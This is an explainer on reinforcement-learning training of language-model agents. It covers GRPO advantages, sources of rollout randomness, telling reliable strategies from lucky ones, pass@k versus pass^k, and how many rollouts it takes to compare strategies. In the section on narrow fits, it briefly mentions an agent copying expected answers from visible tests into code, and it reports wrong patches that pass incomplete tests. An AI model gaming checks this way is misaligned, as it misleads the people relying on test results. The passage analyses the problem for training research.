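# How many rollouts it takes to tell reliable strategies from lucky ones in long-horizon agent training

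## How agents are trained from repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led up to a good score more likely. Since about 2024, developers have applied it to agents built on language models. In such an agent, the model reads a task, calls a tool such as a shell or a web browser, reads the output, and keeps calling tools until it finishes or runs out of time. Usually the agent attempts each task several times, and training then shifts the model towards what the successful attempts did. Some attempts succeed because the agent used an approach that usually works, but others succeed by luck with one that rarely does, and both earn the same score. How many attempts it takes to tell the two apart is a statistical question, and answering it just by running many attempts is slow because a single attempt at a long task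 can now take hours.

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug eight times from the same starting point. Seven attempts end with failing tests. In the other, the agent deletes a cache directory with no obvious connection to the bug, then edits a function, and the tests pass. Training then raises the probability of everything the agent did in that attempt, including the deletion. But one success in eight is consistent with at least three explanations. A stale cache may have been hiding the effect of the fix, in which case clearing it is a good habit. The edit alone may have fixed the bug. Or the tests may pass about one time in eight for any half-sensible patch.

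Successes reached through a messy process are common enough to matter. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs of a coding agent on eight different models and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached a working patch through things like blind retries, regression cycles or missing verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. The tests gave these runs the same mark as the clean ones. The label describes how the agent reached the patch and doesn't measure its odds of succeeding again, so the 10.7% is not a count of flukes.

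### Policies, rollouts and returns

The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model viewed as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, given everything in its context so far. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training changes. A *task* $x$ is a goal with a starting state and some way to check completion, for instance a bug report, a repository and a set of tests. A *rollout* $\tau$ is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final outcome, and its *return* is the total reward it earns, here usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the setup of *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), an action in an agent task is the model's whole response at one turn, which may run to many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and the reward typically comes only at the end.

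Training is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the policy being updated. The alternative is to train on a fixed set of attempts collected from the initial model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared the two on mathematics problems by fine-tuning one model on correct answers from the initial model and another on correct answers from its own current version. The two models performed about equally early on, but the second was clearly better later. This is expected, because a model makes different mistakes as it changes, and old attempts contain fewer and fewer of them. On-policy training also means that the policy generates its own training data. If one update makes a useless step more common, the next batch of rollouts will contain more of it, giving later batches more chances to correct or repeat the mistake.

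### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most of this literature uses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO at scale to mathematics, code and logic problems. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes GRPO with outcome rewards as the default starting point for training search agents.

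A step begins with a batch of tasks. For each task the current policy produces a *group* of $G$ rollouts, sampled separately from the same start ($G$ is 8 in some of the experiments below and 16 in others). A grader then gives each rollout its return $r_i$. For a coding task this means running the tests on the final patch. Next the trainer turns the returns into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the group as a whole:

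$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

The group mean $\bar r$ is the baseline. It estimates how well the current policy does on this task, so a success counts for less on an easy task than on a hard one. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to make this estimate. GRPO uses the group's rollouts instead, so it needs several per task.

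Last comes the update. In the simple form that Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, give, the trainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i \log p_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum over every token the model wrote in it. (Tool outputs are in the transcript too, but the model did not choose them, and the trainer leaves them out.) So each of those tokens gets the same multiplier $A_i$. If $A_i$ is positive the update pushes all of the rollout's actions up, and if it is negative it pushes them all down. This is *trajectory-level credit*. At no point does the procedure ask which action made the difference, although some newer methods do try to give each step its own advantage.

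Working implementations add a correction for rollouts that are slightly out of date. The objective in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability for the output to the old policy's, and clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Some lag is hard to avoid on long tasks. In *QWENGYRE*, a training system from Alibaba, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the policy advance by an average of 1 or 1.5 training steps between when a group of rollouts enters the queue and when the trainer uses it, so the training is only approximately on-policy.

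### The advantage in numbers

With eight rollouts and one success, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The success gets $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$ and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. With seven successes and one failure, each success gets about $+0.38$ and the failure gets about $-2.65$.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
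|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(Code that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the one-in-eight group. Nothing below depends on this.)

In the table, a lone success gets the largest upward push, even though that single rollout is the only evidence that the approach works. A lone failure gets the largest downward push. If a strategy works seven times in eight, its one failure therefore gets a large penalty, which the seven small rewards exactly offset within the group.

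The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and this gives the method some power to sort useful actions from idle ones. Take the bug again, and suppose all eight rollouts open with the same command. That command collects +2.65 once and −0.38 seven times, which comes to nothing, as it should, because it cannot explain why one rollout did better than the rest. The cache deletion occurs only in the success and keeps the full +2.65. Had the agent also deleted the cache in three of the failed rollouts, the total would have been about +1.51. So the group does carry evidence about the deletion, but only to the extent that other rollouts happened to try it. (The sums are exact only for actions taken in identical contexts. After the first few turns the rollouts are usually in different situations, and the cancellation gets looser.)

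*AdaStep* (2026) reports a case in which a useless action got credit. In a household task that required cooling an object, the agent cleaned something, which did not help. One of four rollouts still succeeded because of later actions. Although the training method credited individual steps separately, it gave the cleaning an advantage of 4.13 in the successful rollout and −0.74 in each of the other three.

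*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Xiaomi's coding agents, which uses $r_i - \bar r$ as the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success in eight rollouts then gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Skipping the division leaves the ratio between these two values unchanged, but it reduces the weight of groups with a single success relative to balanced groups. The positive advantages in a group with one success in eight add up to 44% of those in a group with four, compared with 66% when the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

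### Groups in which every rollout ends the same way

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every return equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. A group with identical returns contributes nothing to the update, however much compute it used.

This happens often. Zhai and Wang ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, with eight rollouts per task. Every rollout failed in 25 groups, every rollout succeeded in 14, and the other 61 were mixed. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, we would expect fewer than 1 uniform group in 100. At 10% or 90%, we would expect about 43. The 39 uniform groups they saw suggest that many tasks were either quite hard or quite easy for that model. Uniform groups also shrink the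 gradient, because their rollouts still count towards $N$ in the average. If half the rollouts in a batch have zero advantage, the gradient from the other half is halved.

A common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full of mixed ones. Dong and colleagues do this. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight contain no success, and the trainer discards them. About 97% of the remaining groups contain exactly one success, which receives an advantage of +2.65. The trainer reinforces each of these lone successes equally, whether it is the first instance of a good method or an accident.

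Even when every rollout in a group earns the same return, the weights can still change, because many implementations also penalise the policy for drifting away from a reference model (the KL penalty), and that term does not depend on the returns. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training on 190 mathematics problems on which a model had either succeeded in all of 512 rollouts or failed in all of them. The weights still changed, but the advantages vanished, so the rewards contributed nothing and the penalty dominated the update.

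### How long "long-horizon" is

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions needed to complete it from its initial state. Horizon is therefore a property of the task, separate from how much text a model can attend to at once. A model with a short context can still work through a long task if the software around it summarises old material.

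Rollouts have quickly grown longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped its outputs at 1,024 tokens in 2024. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, reports that agent rollouts take 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Wang and colleagues report rollouts with hundreds of model–environment interactions and nearly a million tokens, including context the model rereads at each call. When they trained a 122-billion-parameter model to build software repositories from written specifications, the average rollout took 1.93 hours. Each of these rollouts still yields one score, and the trainer assigns the same advantage to all the model-written tokens it keeps from that rollout.

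Much of the experimental evidence comes from far shorter tasks than these. Zhai and Wang's household rollouts stop after 30 steps.

### Where the randomness comes from

Even when the policy and the task are fixed, the return varies from one rollout to the next. Part of this variation comes from *sampling*, in which the software draws each token at random using the probabilities the policy assigns. GRPO depends on this variation, since eight identical rollouts would give it nothing to compare. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between rollouts in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of twelve coding-agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies.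 For one configuration, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the issues, while all five succeeded on only 15.5%. On about 37% of the issues, then, the same agent succeeded in some of its five attempts and failed in others.

The runs were not repeatable even with the sampling temperature set to zero, which should make the software always pick the most probable token. The inference engine that executes the model rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, and one different token early on is enough to change the rest of the run.

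The *environment* adds its own variation. Web pages change, commands time out, and the same tool call can return different output on different days. The training system is also a source of variation. Wang and colleagues point out that if it fails to serve a model call in time, the agent's software may stall, and the rollout then fails for reasons unrelated to the policy's decisions.

The *grader* is the remaining source. Some tests pass or fail at random on unchanged code. Others are repeatable but incomplete. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises a manual analysis of 251 patches, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. An incomplete test will pass the same wrong patch every time, so the chance lies in whether a given rollout produces such a patch. Sometimes the grader crashes and returns no verdict. Dong and colleagues exclude rollouts that they cannot evaluate because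 of infrastructure failures. Wang and colleagues retry a failed evaluation and drop the rollout from training if no valid score arrives in time, so that a missing grade is not counted as a zero.

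## What makes a success reliable or lucky

When people call a successful rollout lucky, they may mean that its strategy usually fails, that one of its steps did nothing, that the strategy works only on that task, or that the agent completed the task in a messy way. These faults need different checks. For instance, running the task again several times shows whether the strategy usually fails, but not whether each step was useful.

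### The success probability of a strategy

A strategy is a class of rollouts that share the same consequential choices, whatever their wording. Two rollouts that both clear the cache and then edit the parser follow the same strategy even if they use different shell commands. Write $\pi(z\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy follows strategy $z$ on task $x$, and $p(z,x)$ for the probability that a rollout following $z$ succeeds. The policy's success rate on the task is then

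$$p(x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,p(z,x).$$

A strategy is reliable on a task if $p(z,x)$ is high, and a success is lucky if $p(z,x)$ was low for the strategy that produced it. There is no natural cut-off between the two. A strategy that works 30% of the time produces fairly lucky successes, but training should still favour it if everything else the policy tries works 5% of the time.

A strategy's probability of success also depends on the policy that carries it out. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test environment in which the agent takes 100 steps and its first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides the reward almost at once, and the agent's later actions have no effect. An agent that has learned the right final action succeeds every time on the skill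 branch. An untrained agent that picks its final action at random succeeds half the time on either branch, so for that agent the skill branch is no more reliable than the coin flip. Rollouts therefore measure how well a strategy works under the current policy, and can underestimate a strategy that the policy could learn to execute well.

To ask whether a strategy is reliable in general, we need an average over tasks. If $D(x)$ is the frequency of task $x$, a sensible average weights each task by how often the policy uses the strategy there:

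$$\bar p(z) = \frac{\sum_x D(x)\,\pi(z\mid x)\,p(z,x)}{\sum_x D(x)\,\pi(z\mid x)}.$$

The weighting matters for specialised strategies. Suppose a debugging trick works 95% of the time in projects built on the Django web framework and never elsewhere. Its $\bar p(z)$ is 95% for a policy that uses it only in Django projects, but 9.5% for a policy that tries it in every project when one in ten uses Django.

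### Weak strategies, idle actions and narrow fits

In the simplest case, a success is lucky because a weak strategy happened to work. A success is harder to classify when it comes from an excellent strategy that appears only once. Suppose the policy uses its usual strategy, which works 1% of the time, in 99 out of 100 rollouts, and a different strategy, which works 90% of the time, in the remaining one. The usual strategy then produces a success in 0.99% of all rollouts and the rare one in 0.9%, so nearly half of all successes come from the excellent strategy. If only one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets the same advantage whichever strategy produced it.

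The definition still handles this case correctly, because it measures how often the strategy works once the policy has chosen it. Sampling the rare strategy was lucky because $\pi(z\mid x)$ is low, but $p(z,x)$ is still 90%. A rule that threw out lone successes as probable flukes would usually discard this one, because when the rare strategy succeeds, there is about a seven-in-eight chance that the other seven rollouts in its group all fail.

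Useless actions in a successful rollout are a different problem, because even a strategy that works every time can include them. Sahoo and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 fixed a Django bug by editing one line at step 6. The tests passed at step 43, but the agent continued for another 57 steps, rereading the same directories. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens. Trajectory-level credit would give each of those 57 steps the same advantage as the edit. Repeating the whole run wouldn't show that those steps were useless, since it might well succeed again. Showing that would require comparing rollouts that took a given step with rollouts that reached the same point and did something else.

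An action contributes nothing if taking it doesn't change the probability of success, averaged over what could happen next. Suppose an agent backs up a database before changing its format, and the change goes smoothly. The backup made no difference in that rollout, but if such changes sometimes fail, backing up raises the success rate and deserves credit. If a policy always runs two equivalent checks, dropping either one changes nothing, so each contributes zero, even though dropping both would lower the success rate. An action's contribution therefore depends on what else the policy does.

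A strategy can also succeed every time on one task and fail on the next. For example, reading the expected answer in a visible test and writing it into the code has a $p(z,x)$ close to 1 and a low $\bar p(z)$. Only rollouts on other tasks can expose this. The definition is hard to apply, though, because every bug fix is specific to its bug. The same rollout can be described as "change the comparison on line 214", which works on exactly one task, or as "find the line that raises the exception and check its boundary conditions", which may work on hundreds. Whether the success counts as narrow depends on which description we test, and a weight update is not tied to either of them. We have to run the updated policy on other tasks to find out what the model learned.

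### Correct results from a poor process

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run a "Lucky Pass" if its process score is below 47 out of 100. To compute the score, their software merges five other passing runs of the same task into a graph of known routes to a solution. The score depends mainly on how much of the best-matching route the run covers and on whether the agent moves from exploring to editing to checking without much backtracking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest share of Lucky Passes (0.5%) and GPT-4.1 the largest (23.2%).

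The score does not estimate $p(z,x)$, and the two can differ. Suppose an agent guesses patches at random, each with a 20% chance of being right, and reruns the tests after every guess. It succeeds within ten guesses 89% of the time, so it is fairly reliable even though its process is poor and can take many test runs.

The 122 Lucky Passes include several examples of this. In 41, the agent made a partial fix that passed because the tests didn't cover the missing part, so the same fix would normally pass again. Another 19 were very short runs in which the agent checked nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these, including six on a single scikit-learn task. It averaged only about five runs per task, so those six were probably all or nearly all of its attempts there, which suggests a high success rate on that task. A further 15 were valid but unusual solutions that scored low because the reference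 runs had taken another route. A rare but excellent strategy would score low for the same reason. Leaving out these 15 lowers the overall share of Lucky Passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

Low-scoring passes don't seem to be mostly flukes. If they were, they should be more common on tasks where most runs fail, but across the 47 tasks, the correlation between the share of failed runs and the average score of the passing ones was 0.00. Opus 4.6 also passed more often than GPT-4o (77.3% vs. 34.9%) yet had a higher rate of Lucky Passes (18.7% vs. 4.1%). Process and outcome are still related. On a similar score, a randomly chosen passing run beat a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time, so a messy process is some evidence of a lower chance of success, but not enough to label a single rollout.

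On one task from the Python library Requests, two runs passed with no logged edit to the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading files. Either the tests can pass on the unrepaired code or the logs missed an edit. If the tests can pass without a repair, an agent that changes nothing has a reasonable chance of success on this task, and $p(z,x)$ depends as much on the grader as on the agent.

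### Splitting a return into skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) defines luck quantitatively. It starts with an example in which two people buy lottery tickets, each choosing their own numbers, and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference between the outcomes is due to luck rather than their choices.

Let $V(s)$ be the average return from state $s$ when the current policy continues from there, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the average return when the agent first takes action $a$ and the policy then continues. For a task whose only reward is the final outcome $R$, and leaving out discounting, the two parts are

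$$A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t), \qquad B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The skill term, $A_t$, measures how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average choice in that state. The luck term, $B_t$, measures how much better the next state was than expected after that action. Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment as a second player, "nature", whose move picks the next state, so $B_t$ is the advantage of nature's move.

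At each step the two terms add up to $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in expected return. Summed over the rollout, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the starting value:

$$R = V(s_0) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t.$$

Suppose an agent must get a data file and then write a script that uses it. In the first turn, it either downloads the file from a server that is up half the time or rebuilds the file from raw data, which always works. The policy picks each option half the time. In the second turn, it writes the script, and gets it right 80% of the time with the downloaded file and 60% of the time with the rebuilt one, which is messier. Without a file, the rollout fails.

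Downloading succeeds overall with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and rebuilding with probability 0.6, so the starting value is 0.5. Choosing to download has a skill term of −0.1, and choosing to rebuild has +0.1.

| Rollout | Starting value | First choice (skill) | Server (luck) | Script (skill) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download, server up, script right | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |
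| Download, server up, script wrong | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Download, server down | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild, script right | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | 1 |
| Rebuild, script wrong | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent made the worse choice and succeeded anyway because the server was up. Trajectory-level credit can't separate the choice from the luck. In a large group, the mean return is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every action in a successful rollout gets +1, including the choice to download. Over many rollouts, these errors average out. Downloading gets +1 in 40% of cases and −1 in 60%, so its average is −0.2, which has the right sign. With only a few rollouts, the average can easily have the wrong sign, and how many are enough is a question for statistical tests.

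The table counts the policy's own later randomness as skill. The agent samples its script token by token and sometimes gets it wrong, and the result is counted as +0.2 or −0.8 of skill even though the agent had no more control over the draw than over the server. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that instead evaluates one action at a time and counts both external factors and the agent's subsequent actions as luck. When the first choice is evaluated this way, the quality of the script is also luck. The method comes from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which gives the example of Alice, a player who makes mistakes but wins because her teammate is strong. Standard training makes all of Alice's moves more likely, including her mistakes. The teammate counts as luck under either definition,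 since Alice doesn't control the teammate's skill or moves.

The second boundary is more useful for deciding whether a strategy is reliable, because another attempt would also redraw the later samples. This matters a good deal for coding agents, whose variation comes largely from the model. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs of one model on a Django task, at temperature zero, that share their first 93 tokens and then phrase the next thought slightly differently. In one run, the agent searches a single file it assumes is right, later inserts the new method in the wrong place, and fails. In the other, it searches the whole directory and succeeds.

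If the sandbox is deterministic, $B_t$ is zero at every step, and the split assigns the whole difference between those runs to skill. If a strategy works one time in eight because the model usually botches an edit, its successes would involve no luck by this split, even though they are lucky by the definition based on $p(z,x)$. The luck term is useful when the environment is random. When Pan and Schölkopf added an estimate of it to a training method, agents learned better in small video games with random transitions, but it made little difference in deterministic ones.

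### Succeeding sometimes and succeeding always

Two standard measures describe how consistent an agent is. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ do. For a task with success probability $p$ and independent attempts, they are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. When $c$ of $m$ recorded attempts succeeded, the usual estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

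averaged over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues computed both from their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did so with three runs per task on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office, web and programming tasks that take about 20 turns each. The table gives two agents from the first study and three from the second.

| Agent | Benchmark | $k$ | One attempt | Any of $k$ | All $k$ |
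|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Toolathlon | 3 | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% |
| o3 | Toolathlon | 3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Toolathlon | 3 | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% |

DeepSWE-preview is an open model fine-tuned for coding agents. If it had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 88% of tasks and all five on 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together, so there must be many tasks that it solves nearly always or nearly never. Tasks it never fails make up at most 15.5% of the benchmark, so at least 55% of its successful attempts were on tasks it sometimes fails. For Devstral-2, the same calculation gives at least 23%. The success rate on one attempt doesn't determine how consistent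 a model is. In the last two rows of the table, o3 and Grok 4 Fast have nearly the same rate, but Grok 4 Fast is much less consistent.

Pass@k and pass^k describe the policy as a whole, not its individual strategies. An agent that solves a task half the time may have one strategy that works half the time, or it may choose equally often between a strategy that always works and one that never does. Both metrics are identical in the two cases. In the second case, though, training can raise the success rate just by making the agent choose the working strategy more often, while in the first it has to improve the strategy itself.

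### Whether successful runs follow a common path

Lee compared the tools an agent used in its good and bad runs. Of 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs each, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. To score a run, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs on the same task, excluding runs from the same model family. A run's *adherence* is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined.

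Among 488 mixed pairs, successful runs averaged 0.060 higher in adherence than failed runs by the same model on the same task (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). In Lee's regression, a difference of that size is associated with a success probability about 5.3 percentage points higher. The successful runs were more adherent in only about 60% of the pairs.

Lee interprets this as causal. Comparing a model with itself on one task rules out two obvious alternatives, that better models adhere more and that easier tasks attract more uniform solutions. The remaining variation comes from sampling, which Lee takes to be independent of whether a run would succeed. But random sampling doesn't randomly assign adherence. Each run's random draws affect everything in it, so misreading a file early on could cause both odd tool calls and failure, even if the odd calls did no harm. Lee concedes that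 the design can't exclude such an unobserved cause.

Failure may also lower adherence, rather than the reverse. In Lee's worked example, the common set for a task is three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. A run that gets stuck never reaches the last two, so its adherence is low because it failed. The timing fits this explanation. The gap was indistinguishable from zero at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through a run, barely significant at 75%, and clear only at the end. Lee interprets the same pattern as gradual drift, and reports that an unusual tool call makes the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, but a stuck agent would also produce this regularity.

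The within-pair association is solid, since it holds under several definitions of the common tools, but the causal claim remains unproven. Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate by 8.8 points, but this is a regression prediction that assumes adherence causes success. He proposes testing that assumption by copying a run at the three-quarter mark, letting one copy continue, steering the other back towards the common tools, and comparing how often each succeeds.

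## How many attempts separate two strategies on one task

Suppose we could sort the rollouts of one task by strategy and count each strategy's successes and failures. This section estimates how many rollouts of each strategy we would need to tell which is more reliable. We first assume that rollouts are independent, that each strategy has a fixed success probability, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real training violates all three assumptions, mostly in ways that increase the number of rollouts needed.

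### What one success shows

Suppose 10% of the strategies a policy tries are reliable and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. If the policy tries 100 strategies once each, we expect 9 successes from the 10 reliable ones and 18 from the other 90. A strategy that succeeds on its single attempt therefore has a 9 in 27, or 1/3, chance of being reliable.

More attempts change this estimate quickly. The odds that the strategy is reliable start at 1 to 9. Each success multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each failure divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. The chance that the strategy is reliable is 69% after two successes out of two, 91% after three out of three, and 22% after two successes and one failure.

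Three attempts can raise the probability to 91% only because the two kinds of strategy have such different success rates. If the weak strategies succeeded 60% of the time, each success would multiply the odds that a strategy is reliable by only 1.5, and reaching 91% would take eleven successes in a row. A strategy with a 90% success rate would manage that only 31% of the time.

The answer also depends on the starting share of reliable strategies, which nobody knows in practice. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, a strategy that succeeds in three out of three attempts has a 48% chance of being reliable. A 95% confidence interval for the success probability doesn't require assuming a share, but it is wide after only a few attempts. One success in one attempt rules out only probabilities below 2.5%. Three out of three rules out those below 29%, and eight out of eight those below 63%.

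### The sample-size formula

Now take two strategies with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and run each one $n$ times. The difference between their observed success rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A statistical test declares the strategies different if the observed difference exceeds $z_a$ standard errors, where $z_a$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, counting errors in both directions. For the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time (its *power*), the true difference has to lie a further $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors out. Solving for $n$ gives the number of rollouts per strategy:

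$$n = \frac{(z_a+z_b)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a one-sided version of this formula to decide how many times to run an agent before concluding that a new version is worse than the old one. Testing for a difference in only one direction, at the same 5% risk, reduces the number of runs needed by about a fifth.

A trainer may not need a test this strict. It could favour whichever strategy has the better record and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. The last column of the table gives the rollouts needed for the better strategy to come out ahead 90% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. These values come from the same formula with $z_a = 0$ and $z_b = 1.28$.

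| Success probabilities | Rollouts per strategy for the test (5% error, 80% power) | Rollouts per strategy to rank them correctly 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 17 | 4 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 91 | 19 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 385 | 81 |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | 1,562 | 327 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2,316 | 485 |

The gap between the two probabilities matters most, because the formula squares it. Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the requirement from 385 to about 1,560 rollouts per strategy. A large ratio doesn't help much when both strategies rarely work. In the last row, one strategy succeeds twice as often as the other, yet the test needs over 2,000 rollouts of each.

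A single group of 8 or 16 rollouts is enough to rank two strategies fairly well if it contains several rollouts of each, and one strategy nearly always works while the other works half the time. It isn't enough when their success rates differ by only ten points. But each update is only a small step, so a wrong ranking in one batch does limited harm if later batches correct it. The next section covers how evidence builds up across updates.

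Certifying that one strategy meets a fixed standard also takes many trials. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials when the requirement is an 85% success rate. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so 50 trials are too few to tell whether it meets the standard. Ninety passes out of 100 would still be inconclusive, but 180 out of 200 would be enough to certify it.

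The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for small $n$. For success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, it gives 4 rollouts per strategy. With four each, the only result that reaches the 5% level in Fisher's exact test (a somewhat cautious test designed for small counts) is four successes against none. That happens 27% of the time, so the power is well below the intended 80%. With eight rollouts each, the power is 79%. When the formula gives a single-digit answer, it is therefore safer to double it.

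### Strategies that the policy rarely tries

The table is for equal numbers of rollouts of both strategies, but in training the policy samples strategies, often very unevenly. A strategy sampled 5% of the time appears in one of every 20 rollouts on average, so collecting 17 rollouts of it takes an average of 340 rollouts in total, and collecting 385 takes an average of 7,700.

This overstates the number of rollouts needed a little, because by then the policy has used the common strategy thousands of times. We know its success rate precisely, so almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rare one. To tell a rare strategy that works 60% of the time from a common one that works 50% of the time, we then need about 200 rollouts of the rare strategy instead of 385. That still means about 4,000 rollouts in total, compared with 770 if the policy used both equally often.

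A rare strategy that the policy picks 2% of the time is absent from 85% of groups of eight and 72% of groups of sixteen. It appears twice or more in only about 1% of groups of eight, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from groups in which one rollout used it and the rest used other strategies.

The bug-fixing example has this form, since only one of the eight rollouts succeeded and only that rollout deleted the cache. If deleting the cache had no effect, the success would have fallen on that rollout one time in eight. When an action appears in only one of eight rollouts, the probability of getting such a result by chance is therefore at least 12.5%, whatever happens in the other seven. With sixteen rollouts the minimum is 6.25%, which is still above the conventional 5% threshold.

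### Picking the best of many

The policy may try dozens of strategies on one task, and choosing the ones with the best records introduces a bias, because a good record is partly luck. In the earlier example, 100 strategies were tried once each and 27 succeeded, so all 27 have a perfect record. If we run them again, the 9 reliable ones succeed 90% of the time and the 18 weak ones 20% of the time, for an average of 43%. The first round overstated their success rate because we used it both to choose the strategies and to measure them.

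Longer records reduce the bias but don't remove it. Suppose the policy has 50 strategies, each with a 50% chance of success, and tries each one eight times. There is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds seven or more times. Someone who saw only that strategy's record would think the strategy was excellent.

Fresh rollouts of the chosen strategy fix the problem, since they played no part in the choice. On-policy training supplies some of these whenever the updated policy tries the strategy on the task again. Another fix is to require stronger evidence when there are more candidates. Dividing the 5% error risk among 50 comparisons raises $z_a$ from 1.96 to 3.29, which increases the rollouts needed to distinguish success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 from 385 per strategy to about 840. Fifty comparisons therefore roughly double the number of rollouts each strategy needs, while halving the gap between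 success rates quadruples it. The total is still large because there are 50 strategies to test.

### What the best possible method would need

So far each strategy has received a fixed number of rollouts. A more efficient method could drop clearly weak strategies early and give more rollouts to the contenders. Statisticians study this as *best-arm identification*, a name that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each arm has an unknown average payout, each pull gives one random payout, and the aim is to find the arm with the highest average. Here an arm is a strategy and a pull is a rollout.

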